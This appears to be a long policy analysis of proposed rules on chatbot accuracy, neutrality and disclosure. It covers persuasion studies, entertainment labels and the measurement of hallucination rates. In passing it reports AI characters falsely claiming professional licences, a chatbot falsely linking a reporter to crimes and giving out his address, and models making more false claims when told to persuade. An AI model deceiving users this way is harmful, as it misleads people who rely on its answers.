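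xAI's challenge to California's training-data law is now testing these rules for AI. The company sued in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI argues that "consumer curiosity" does not justify compelling speech. S.T.O.P., a privacy group that supports the law, compares the required summaries to ingredient labels.

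In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models, and he rejected xAI's claim that the law was an attempt to root out bias. But he applied *Central Hudson* instead of the easier *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. He also thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would stop. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

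The same appeals court had decided a case about climate reporting nine days before that hearing. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court held that the state probably could not make them report emissions from their suppliers and customers, or publish reports on the financial risks of climate change. If the court takes a similar approach to AI, a company's duty to list its own training sources should be easier to defend than a duty to assess how those sources might bias its chatbot's answers. Sokhansanj and Arnold likewise advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements.

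This distinction also explains why many opponents of the FTC's proposal accept some disclosure but reject the notice that would let a company escape a charge of deception. Publishing an existing system prompt shows readers what the company told the model, without requiring the company to describe or defend its politics. The notice would require the company to say that its chatbot puts ideology ahead of the best answer, which the company may not believe. Szóka and colleagues point out that companies usually make editorial choices because they think those choices improve the answers. The three advocacy groups compare such a notice to a loyalty oath and cite a 2015 ruling in which the court objected to making a company "publicly condemn itself".

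A system prompt can still deal with controversial subjects, and after *NIFLA* a company could argue that this makes disclosing the prompt controversial too. The 2024 ruling on social media suggests a good reply, since the judges distinguished disclosing existing policies from writing new reports on topics the state had chosen. A law requiring companies to publish their whole system prompts would be closer to requiring disclosure of existing policies than a law covering only instructions about race or elections. The same reasoning would cover raters' instructions, which also already exist, but not an order to write a new report on whether those instructions are biased.

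## How much people rely on chatbots and how far the answers move them

The British argument for impartiality rules is that broadcasting has unusual influence over its audience. The same argument could also justify special duties for chatbots if people trust them more than other sources, check them less, or change their minds more after using them. Most of the research concerns news and politics, so it is of little help in judging other uses, such as a parent asking for a medicine dose.

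### Use for news and politics

The latest annual digital news report from the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute (2026) draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call chatbots their main news source. Weekly use did not rise in the UK or the US, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*.

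Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It is also much higher among people who follow the news closely, so many current users have other sources to check an answer against. Teenagers may have fewer. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* cites Pew Research Center surveys in which one in five American teenagers regularly got news from chatbots.

More people may turn to chatbots around elections. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election. About 13% of eligible voters, or a third of those who used chatbots at all, had used one to look up political information before voting. In a separate question about sources used over the previous four weeks, 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% for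 television and 29% for internet search.

Politics is still a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used language models to classify 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them. Most users in the political conversations wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and few stated an opinion. Zu's definition of politics is broad enough to include a question about how a state benefit works.

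The people in these collections had agreed to release their conversations, tried out models on a public comparison site, or shared a link, so they do not represent all users. But ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, so even a small share of their conversations would be a large number.

### Trust and checking

In the Reuters Institute survey, 20% of respondents said they trusted news from chatbots, while 37% said they trusted most news most of the time. Among people who use chatbots, 44% trusted news from them. Luettgau and colleagues found that 87% of people who had used chatbots for political information considered them accurate, and 62% considered them politically neutral.

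That last figure supports the FTC's view of what users expect better than the agency's own evidence does, although users may believe a chatbot is neutral without having been promised that it is. The FTC claims that people accept answers unchecked over 90% of the time. That number is 100% minus the 8.7% of users whom Anthropic saw checking important facts in their conversations with Claude, so it leaves out any checking done elsewhere.

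The Reuters Institute's figures suggest that such checking is common. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% used chatbots for news, so this is roughly four in ten users. People who click through from chatbots are also more likely than search or social media users to say they want to verify the news. These figures are self-reported, and people probably overstate how often they check, but the gap between 8.7% and four in ten is too wide to treat the FTC's figure as a measure of blind trust.

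### Chatbots told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest persuasion experiments. Nearly 77,000 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular side on one of 707 issues. On average, people moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than a control group did. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points.

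Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6, but it also made them less accurate. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and an automated fact-checker rated 62% of them accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Professional fact-checkers gave similar ratings on a sample of claims.

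When the researchers told one model in the experiments to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness seems to depend more on the number of claims than on whether they are true, and a model pushed to make more claims makes more mistakes. A duty of accuracy could therefore remove many false claims without making chatbots much less persuasive, so people who worry mainly about political influence would need a different rule.

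An even-handed accuracy rule might also affect left and right unequally. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The Spokesman-Review reports that in this research, which also covered Canada and Poland, chatbots arguing for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. A regulator who penalised every false claim equally would have penalised the right-leaning chatbots more, and would have had trouble convincing supporters of those politicians that this was fair.

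*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, who could win prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

| Persuader | Average movement towards the persuader's side, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
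| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The AI wrote almost 300 words per message and replied at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half to reply. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from how much it can write in a given time.

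Participants were barely more likely to think their conversation partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the claims in the conversation were false (a correlation of 0.05). This weakens the companies' reply that users can look out for errors themselves.

At a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. One conversation is therefore unlikely to determine how someone votes a year later, but one in the last week of a campaign could still affect their vote.

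### Ordinary answers and warnings about bias

Companies do not normally instruct their chatbots to win arguments. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports on an experiment in which AI summaries of historical events subtly shifted readers' social and political opinions, even though the summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions. The researchers attribute this to slants that the models picked up in training, which affect how they frame a story, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*.

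This is good evidence that a true answer can influence people politically, as in the example of the slanted reply about nuclear power. It is weaker support for the FTC's proposal, because nobody had secretly steered these summaries. A ban on hidden steering would not affect them, whereas a positive duty of neutrality would require the company to find and correct the slant.

Luettgau and colleagues had 1,711 people research political topics with GPT-4o. For some participants, the chatbot was instructed to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction changed what people came to believe about true and false statements, compared with the ordinary chatbot. These results probably differ from those of the persuasion experiments because the tasks differed. These participants were looking up facts and could direct the conversation, while Hackenburg's participants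 were giving opinions on policy to a chatbot that argued for a position.

If chatbots can steer people's views, warning people about the steering might protect them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested a similar warning on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT tried to correct it over three exchanges. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version, which added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced the effect of the correction by 28%.

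A warning that mentioned bias without identifying the favoured party had significantly less effect than the partisan warnings. This supports the Washington Legal Foundation's fear that a standard disclaimer on every chatbot would give users little information. Even with the strongest warning, most of the persuasive effect remained, so disclosure is only a partial defence against steering. Disclosure also has a drawback, because the chatbot in this experiment argued for the expert view and the warning made people less willing to accept it.

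### Learning facts and spotting fakes

Chatbots can also leave people better informed. In their main experiment, Luettgau and colleagues assigned 1,147 UK residents to research topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by nearly the same amount. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search users. Both groups also moved towards progressive opinions to a similar degree, so a political shift after using a chatbot does not by itself show that the chatbot is more slanted than the web.

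Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found a similar result in two US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People learned more with ChatGPT than with no help, but about as much as with Google. However, *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* found that, in an experiment with GPT-4o and Google News, people who used GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at recognising misinformation. This suggests that users may not know when they need to check an answer.

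There is also good evidence that chatbots can talk people out of false beliefs. A 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that chatbots can also persuade people to adopt such theories. Whether a chatbot weakens or encourages these beliefs depends on its instructions and training, so it matters who sets them.

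People who use a chatbot to spot misinformation may not get better at spotting it on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), an MIT Media Lab study presented at a conference in 2026, followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news pictures and headlines were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The discussions improved their accuracy on the original items by 21 percentage points on average, but their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

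MIT News overstates the data by presenting this as people getting worse at spotting misinformation on their own. The fall appeared only right after people used the chatbot. At the start of each session, before they used it, their accuracy fell by 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant. The researchers mention tiredness as a possible cause, and they had no comparison group that did the same tasks without AI.

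The 21-point gain also overstates the chatbot's benefit in everyday use, because the researchers had removed the 6 items out of 55 that it got wrong.

The study does show that people failed to improve. An earlier experiment by the same team, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), found the same thing with 80 people. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with the chatbot's help and returned to 60% on new items without it. If people come to depend on chatbots in this way, the chatbot's accuracy matters more, because they will be no better at catching its errors after a year of using it.

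### Newspapers, search engines and everyday use

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, some participants only read a 200-word argument written by AI, which is roughly comparable to reading a newspaper editorial. The argument moved them about 7 points, while a conversation with the same model moved people about 10, so most of the effect came from reading a well-made case.

Search engines can also influence opinion. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, cite a 2015 study in which biased search rankings shifted voting preferences by up to 80% in some groups. That percentage is not comparable with points on an agreement scale. Experiments of this kind also use people whose opinions are easy to change. Epstein and colleagues asked Americans to choose between candidates for prime minister of Australia. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results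 change people's opinions about anything at all?*, screened out people with strong opinions on the topics being tested, which included fracking.

Still, anyone who wants to ban secret steering of chatbots because it influences voters should explain why the ban would not also cover search rankings. Special treatment for chatbots is easier to defend on other grounds, such as that a slant is hard to see in a single answer with no other results beside it.

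One weakness of all these experiments is that researchers paid people to take part. Participants in the 2026 persuasion study typically spent 14 minutes discussing a policy someone else had chosen. Zu's data suggest that people at home are more likely to ask for a summary or help with a form. They may also skim the answer or avoid politics. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the conditions in which AI persuaded best would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

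Chatbots could also influence people more in everyday use than in experiments. A person may consult the same chatbot daily for years and come to trust it on work and health before asking about an election. No experiment has followed people for that long, so we don't know whether small shifts add up or keep fading between conversations. The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. Switching to a fairly accurate chatbot may leave someone better informed if they gave up a partisan website, but may not if they gave up a good newspaper.

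## Whether factual use can be separated from entertainment

People on all sides of the debate mostly accept that fiction, role-play and jokes need not be true. Any duty of accuracy therefore needs a way to tell these uses from requests for information, often within one product and sometimes within one conversation. Microsoft's terms of use for Copilot, its consumer chatbot, described the whole product as entertainment, which avoided the need for this distinction.

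### Copilot's terms of use

In October 2025, Microsoft rewrote Copilot's terms to say that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and that users should not rely on it for important advice (Microsoft, 2025). The clause spread on social media in early April 2026 and amused many people, because Microsoft had spent years promoting Copilot as a tool for work. In November 2026, Microsoft was still advertising it as "AI built to help you get things done".

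Some of the mockery was misdirected. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) takes its headline price from Microsoft 365 Copilot, a business product that the clause did not cover, as the article acknowledges. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* explains that the clause applied only to individuals and that business customers have separate contracts.

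But Microsoft also expects individuals to use Copilot for information. In an August note on how the consumer version works, Microsoft (2026) lists answering questions and helping with research among its intended uses. The terms that contained the entertainment clause also told users to check Copilot's answers before making decisions, which would be unnecessary if they used it only for entertainment. The Next Web reports that 44.2% of surveyed people who had stopped using Copilot gave distrust of its answers as their main reason, which suggests that they had wanted more than entertainment.

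Microsoft told PCMag that the phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion in Bing. ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* found similar wording in terms from 2023, which supports part of this account. However, people also use a search companion to get information, so the label did not fit the early version either.

Microsoft promised to change the wording in its next update, but it is unclear whether it has. The company's general Services Agreement, a separate document, changed on 30 September 2026. In its summary of those changes, Microsoft (2026) mentions a renamed Copilot section but not the entertainment clause.

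Other companies also warn users about errors, but differently. Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* quotes OpenAI's terms, which have users agree not to rely on its output as "a sole source of truth or factual information". That wording implies that people will use ChatGPT as one source among several, whereas an entertainment label implies that the product is not a source of information at all.

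### A product sold for role-play

Character.AI has a better claim to the label. Its users invent characters, such as a vampire or a dead emperor, and other users talk to them. For years, each chat carried a reminder that everything the characters said was made up. In late 2024, the company introduced a fuller notice, which told users that the character was not a real person and its words should be treated as fiction. Characters with words such as "therapist" or "doctor" in their names also carried a warning against relying on them for professional advice.

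Users may not believe these notices when the conversation beneath contradicts them. In June 2025, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America complained to the FTC that therapist characters on Character.AI and on a Meta service claimed to hold professional licences. A user who asks such a character whether it is qualified gets a false answer that is more specific than the accurate notice and comes from the character the user has been confiding in.

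Many people also want more than fiction from these characters. The BBC reported in January 2024 that users had exchanged 78 million messages with one Character.AI character called "Psychologist". Some were surely playing, but a person who asks for help with panic attacks wants real help, whatever notice appears beside the chat.

The notice is also too broad to be accurate. If a Marie Curie character correctly says that she was born in Warsaw, that fact is not made up. Users who see many true statements under the same warning may learn to ignore it.

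Little direct evidence exists on how far a fiction notice reduces belief, though DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warnings about political bias were only a partial defence. In November 2025, after lawsuits and pressure from regulators, Character.AI stopped relying on notices to protect children and barred users under 18 from open-ended chats.

### Four tests and four examples

A law could separate information from entertainment by asking how the company markets the product, what the user asked for, what a reasonable user would believe at that moment, or how much harm an error could do. Here is how these tests would apply to four cases:

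- **The story.** A user asks for a tale in which a village healer cures diabetes with cinnamon tea.
- **The persona.** A pupil asks a chatbot playing Marie Curie when she won her first Nobel Prize. It answers 1911, the year of her second. The first was in 1903.
- **The satire.** A user asks for a spoof news report that the finance minister has replaced the treasury with a vending machine.
- **The companion.** A parent who has talked to the same companion character every night for months asks it how much paracetamol to give a feverish toddler. It stays in character and gives a dangerously high figure.

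| Does a duty of accuracy apply? | Marketing | User's request | Reasonable belief | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Yes on a general assistant, no on a storytelling app | No | No, unless the user then asks whether the tea works | Yes if only the worst outcome counts, probably not if its likelihood counts too |
| Persona | Yes on a school app, no on a role-play app | Yes | Yes | No |
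| Satire | Yes on a general assistant, no on a comedy app | No | No for the user, perhaps for people who see the report later | No, though a spoof about polling stations closing early could be different |
| Companion | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |

Marketing is the easiest criterion to check, because advertisements are public and a company knows what it has promised before anyone uses the product. But a marketing test works worst in the most dangerous case, because it exempts a companion chatbot that gives the wrong dose. It could hold a general assistant responsible for what a fictional healer says. It also doesn't clearly classify a product like Copilot, which Microsoft offers for both poems and research.

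Looking at the user's request fixes this, and companies already sort requests to some extent. Microsoft says in its August note that Copilot determines whether a prompt needs a web search and checks for signs that the user wants something creative, such as the opening "write me a …". Opening words are an unreliable sign, though. "Write me a guide to treating croup" begins like a request for a poem, but a parent might follow the guide. A company would have to consider the whole request and notice when the purpose changes, for instance if the person who asked for the story then asks whether cinnamon tea would help their father.

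Whether a duty of accuracy applies to a chatbot's answer should depend more on what the user asked for than on where the material came from. In May 2024, Google's AI summaries included advice to eat at least one small rock a day, taken from a joke in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. The article was entertainment, but the people searching had asked for information, so the duty should cover the answer.

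Many requests mix fact and fiction. On its own, Wachter and colleagues' broad definition of a factual request would cover a request for a novel scene set in Curie's laboratory, since the equipment and the year are matters of fact. They avoid this by also asking whether an average user would reasonably take the answer as true. Someone reading the scene expects invented dialogue and may not care whether the glassware is right. A pupil who asks the Curie persona for a date also expects an invented manner of speaking, but expects the date to be correct.

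Reasonable belief is therefore the best general test, although a company could exploit it. A reasonable user would be less likely to believe a chatbot with a reputation for unreliability, so its maker would have weaker obligations. A federal judge used similar reasoning in 2020 to dismiss a defamation suit against Fox News over Tucker Carlson's programme, partly because viewers should expect him to exaggerate. A regulator could limit this problem by considering how the chatbot presented the particular answer. An exact dose stated without hesitation encourages users to believe it, even if the chatbot is known for mistakes.

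The test also has to account for who the users are, because a lonely person may trust a companion chatbot that a sceptical regulator would not. Under its 1983 policy on deception, the FTC already judges a practice aimed at a particular group, such as children, from that group's point of view.

Possible harm works better as a guide to how careful a company must be than as a test of whether a duty exists. As the only test, it would exclude the wrong Nobel date and most of the small errors that Wachter and colleagues fear will add up. It could also restrict thrillers in which a made-up antidote saves a poisoned character. Once a user might reasonably act on an answer, the precautions should depend on the likely harm. A school app that gets the Nobel date wrong might only need to correct it, but a companion chatbot should not give a toddler's medicine dose without looking it up.

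A company can take such precautions without giving up fiction. In 2024, Character.AI introduced a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention helpline when they type certain phrases about self-harm. A companion chatbot could step out of character when a parent asks about medicine and refer them to the label or a pharmacist. Phrase lists will miss indirect questions and sometimes interrupt a harmless story, so not every miss should count as a breach of a duty of reasonable care.

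### Where each position would draw the line

Supporters of a legal duty of accuracy offer the clearest way to separate factual use from entertainment. Wachter and colleagues consider both what the user asked for and what the user could reasonably believe. Their duty would cover answers about the date of a Nobel Prize or the dose of a medicine, but not stories or spoofs.

The FTC holds that users expect accuracy by default, so it would not accept an entertainment label that appeared only deep in the terms of use, as Copilot's did.

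President Trump's order on government purchasing depends more on the request, since it allows partisan judgements in an answer if the user asks for them. It would therefore allow the spoof about the finance minister. But people who want political neutrality can't exempt entertainment completely, because a company can favour one side in its jokes and poems too. In early 2023, users found that ChatGPT would write a poem admiring Joe Biden but refused to write one admiring Donald Trump. The complaint was about unequal treatment, since neither poem had to be accurate.

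Many opponents of government standards would leave all four examples alone unless someone suffered serious, provable harm or the company broke a specific promise. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group that also opposes the FTC's proposal, instead distinguishes expression from conduct. It treats art, satire and parody as protected, but accepts that governments may regulate decisions about who gets a job, a loan or a home. It cites recent rulings from California and Hawaii that protected AI-generated political speech. In the California case, the judge had earlier found that the state's required label would fill the whole screen of a parody campaign video and obscure the joke.

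This division protects the spoof but does not settle how to treat the companion's advice. The advice is only words, but the parent may measure out medicine because of it. A test based on harm handles this case better, and it fits the exceptions American law already makes for false statements that cause specific injuries.

Supporters of disclosure have the least need to separate factual use from entertainment. A summary of training data is equally useful whether people use the model for research or role-play, and California's training-data law makes no exception for entertainment. Disclosing system prompts is harder, because ordinary users write the instructions for many characters. A law that required every prompt to be public could force a teenager to publish a fictional character's secret backstory. It would make more sense to require disclosure only of the instructions that the company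 adds to every character, including any on medicine or politics.

### How a company could abuse the label

The easiest way for a company to try to avoid a duty of accuracy is to sell a chatbot as a source of answers and call it entertainment in the terms. The Next Web reports that legal analysts read Copilot's entertainment clause as a lawyer's attempt to limit liability. If the law accepted such a label, one sentence could remove the duty from every answer the chatbot gave. An entertainment label should therefore not cancel a duty that arises from how the chatbot answers, though an advertisement that promises reliable answers can strengthen that duty.

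A company could also present an ordinary assistant as a character. It might call the assistant "Doctor Hale", give him a fictional past and a notice at the top of the screen, and then let him answer medical questions. The notice would satisfy a rule based only on labels. To catch this, a regulator could sample conversations to see what people ask. Zu's study suggests that language models could sort the conversations on a large scale, but companion chats are often intimate, so the regulator would need strict privacy rules.

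A company can use humour to disguise political steering in the same way. Suppose it launches a "satirical" news character that invents scandals about one party's candidates and reports the other party's news straight. The company could defend each false story as a joke, but the pattern would still mislead users who came for the news, particularly if the character mixed real and invented stories without marking which were which.

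A company might instead use its terms to shift responsibility to the user. The terms-tracking service ConductAtlas quotes a clause in Microsoft's Services Agreement that forbids people from using its AI for decisions with serious consequences, such as those affecting someone's job or finances, without appropriate human oversight. This resembles the harm test but puts the duty on the customer. The requirement is reasonable for an employer choosing between applicants, but it helps much less when a parent asks a question in the middle of the night, because the parent is the only person available to check the answer and doesn't already know it.

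An "entertainment" label that one user accepts also doesn't settle what the company owes to anyone else. In August 2024, according to The Next Web, Copilot described the German court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered, and gave out his home address. Even if a neighbour who looked him up had agreed that Copilot was only entertainment, it would still have falsely linked Bernklau to other people's crimes.

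## Whether accuracy can be measured well enough to be required

A law requiring accurate answers is useful only if someone can tell whether a company has complied. Broadcasters, newspapers and testing companies have tried to measure how often chatbots get things wrong, and their figures vary enormously. Some of the variation comes from differences between the chatbots, but much of it comes from which questions the testers asked, who graded the answers and what counted as a failure.

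### News questions graded by journalists

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest tests. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They used questions that audiences had searched for, such as who the Pope was and how President Trump had calculated his tariffs. According to their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

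The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing (31% of answers), such as a link to a page that did not support the claim. Only 20% of answers had significant inaccuracies, meaning errors that could materially mislead a reader.

Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, three times ChatGPT's rate and almost five times that of the other two chatbots, so a legal rule about sources would have singled out Google. All four chatbots had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers, so a rule about accuracy would have treated the companies much the same.

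The broadcasters asked the chatbots to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, so the prompts differed somewhat from what an ordinary user would type. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, because they want AI companies to credit them and link to them prominently. Project teams checked every significant issue that a journalist reported, which guards against false alarms. But the published method does not mention two journalists independently grading the same answer, so it is hard to know how much the results depend on the grader.

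### Election questions in 2026

In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots on the US midterm elections to see how often they cite partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers. Alaska has one such site from each side. American Independent Media is behind *The Alaska Independent*, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind *The Alaska Navigator*.

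Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes analysts who found that, of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site and only one answer told the reader that the site was partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the text named no other source.

The analysts based their questions on topics that 12 of these sites had recently covered, so the chatbots were likely to cite them. The 48.2% rate therefore does not apply to election questions in general. Each chatbot also answered only 24 questions, so a few answers could change the rankings. ChatGPT's rate of 70.8% is 17 answers, and the gap between Copilot (54.2%) and Claude (50%) is a single answer. The audit recorded what chatbots cited, not whether their answers were true, and an answer that cites a partisan site can still be accurate.

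NewsGuard sells source ratings. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard's $4.95-a-month browser extension displays these ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so the company benefits if people worry about chatbots' sources. But anyone who has the chatbots' answers can check whether they cite a particular site. The most convincing finding is that 80 of the 81 answers that cited a lookalike site did not tell the reader what it was.

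A broad definition of failure can lead to headlines that overstate how often chatbots are wrong. The testing firm Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. One of Forum AI's own experts nonetheless claimed in the headline of a newsletter article, Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, that the tools are "wrong 90% of the time".

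Even figures for factual errors are hard to compare. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a machine-written comparison of coverage in eight outlets, lists rates from 5.1% to almost 40%. The rates came from different sets of questions and different months.

These rates also don't show whether chatbots are worse than the alternatives. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines on foreign propaganda. A chatbot failed if it repeated a false story or didn't challenge a false premise, while a search engine failed only if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots still failed less often, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). A rule that drove people back to search engines could leave them worse informed, at least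 on this subject.

### Reporting what parties have said

The German and Dutch election test by Peters and colleagues avoided most disputes about the right answer because the parties had stated their own positions. Overall scores in the German test were 91.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 91.3% for GPT-5.4 and 86.6% for the Chinese model Qwen3.6 Flash.

The models differed most in how they handled missing evidence. When the researchers removed the passage that gave a party's position, GPT-5.4 declined to answer every time. Claude and Qwen almost always said the evidence was missing, but often answered from memory anyway and lost marks for it. Yet 93% of Claude's answers from memory and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position.

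Some voters would rather get an answer that is probably right, with a warning, than no answer. The researchers reasonably rewarded abstention, since a party may have changed its position after the model was trained. But a different scoring rule could have produced a different ranking of the same models.

### Guessing and abstaining

The same choice affects general tests of knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. One of the test's measures is the hallucination rate, which covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

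hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. A rate of 50% therefore does not mean that half of all the model's answers were wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, to two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon on its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon on its high setting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 guesses far more, although it gets the most questions right, 79%, and has the best net score, 67 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). Those figures imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrong, out of the 21% it does not get right, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 57%.

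A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B has the lowest rate after the two Google models, at 8%, but it is very small, so it cannot store many facts and must decline many questions.

Suppose a regulator asks two models the same 100 questions. Model A always answers, while Model B abstains when it is unsure:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 32 | 4 |
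| Abstentions | 0 | 36 |
| Share of attempted answers that are right | 68% | 94% |
| Hallucination rate | 32 ÷ 32 = 100% | 4 ÷ 40 = 10% |
| Right minus wrong | 36 | 56 |

A law that required at least 65 right answers would allow A and ban B. B's developer could comply by telling the model to guess. If B guessed on all 36 questions it had declined and got 8 right, it would finish with 68 right and 32 wrong, the same as A. The law would have produced 28 more false statements and 8 more true ones.

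A law that allowed no more than five false statements would ban A and allow B. A's developer could comply by training the model to detect when its answers are likely to be wrong, which is what legislators would want. But the developer could also make the model refuse almost everything, since a model that answered ten easy questions and declined the other 90 would pass.

Limiting the hallucination rate would cause another problem. A model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong ones and no abstentions would have a rate of 100%, the same as A's. It would exceed a limit that B met, even though it gave 35 more right answers than B and only one more wrong one.

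A regulator could instead combine the two aims in one score, adding a point for each right answer and subtracting *k* points for each wrong one. Model A would score 68 − 32*k* and Model B would score 60 − 4*k*. B scores higher if *k* is more than 8/28, or about 0.29, so B is the better model if a wrong answer does more than about 29% as much harm as a right answer does good.

*k* should be very high for a question about a child's medicine dose, because one wrong figure could do more harm than many right ones do good, but it could be close to zero for a question about an old film. No single value suits every question, and a legislature cannot determine by testing what *k* should be.

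Chatbots have already moved from B's behaviour towards A's. The BBC and EBU cite a NewsGuard finding that leading chatbots declined 31% of its news prompts in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same year, the share of answers containing false claims rose from 18% to 35%, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). NewsGuard's headline was that false information had nearly doubled, but the figures also imply that the share of answers that neither declined nor repeated a falsehood rose from 51% to 65%, so whether chatbots got better or worse depends on *k*.

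Reports of a *Washington Post* test of 3,000 voter guides from chatbots show how easily people confuse abstentions with errors. Wilkins (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that the chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and that 22% of the districts they named were wrong. Wilkins calls the 48% an error rate, but a missing district is not a false statement. Out of 100 attempts, the chatbots named about 41 right districts and 11 wrong ones, so they would fail about 11 times under a rule against false statements and 59 times under a rule requiring correct answers.

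### Which questions have settled answers

A regulator can apply a strict accuracy rule only to questions whose answers it can look up. Excluding sourcing problems, the BBC and EBU study found a significant issue in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 40% of answers about whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator. No regulator could write an answer key for the Orbán question, because people disagree about both what he has done and what makes someone a dictator.

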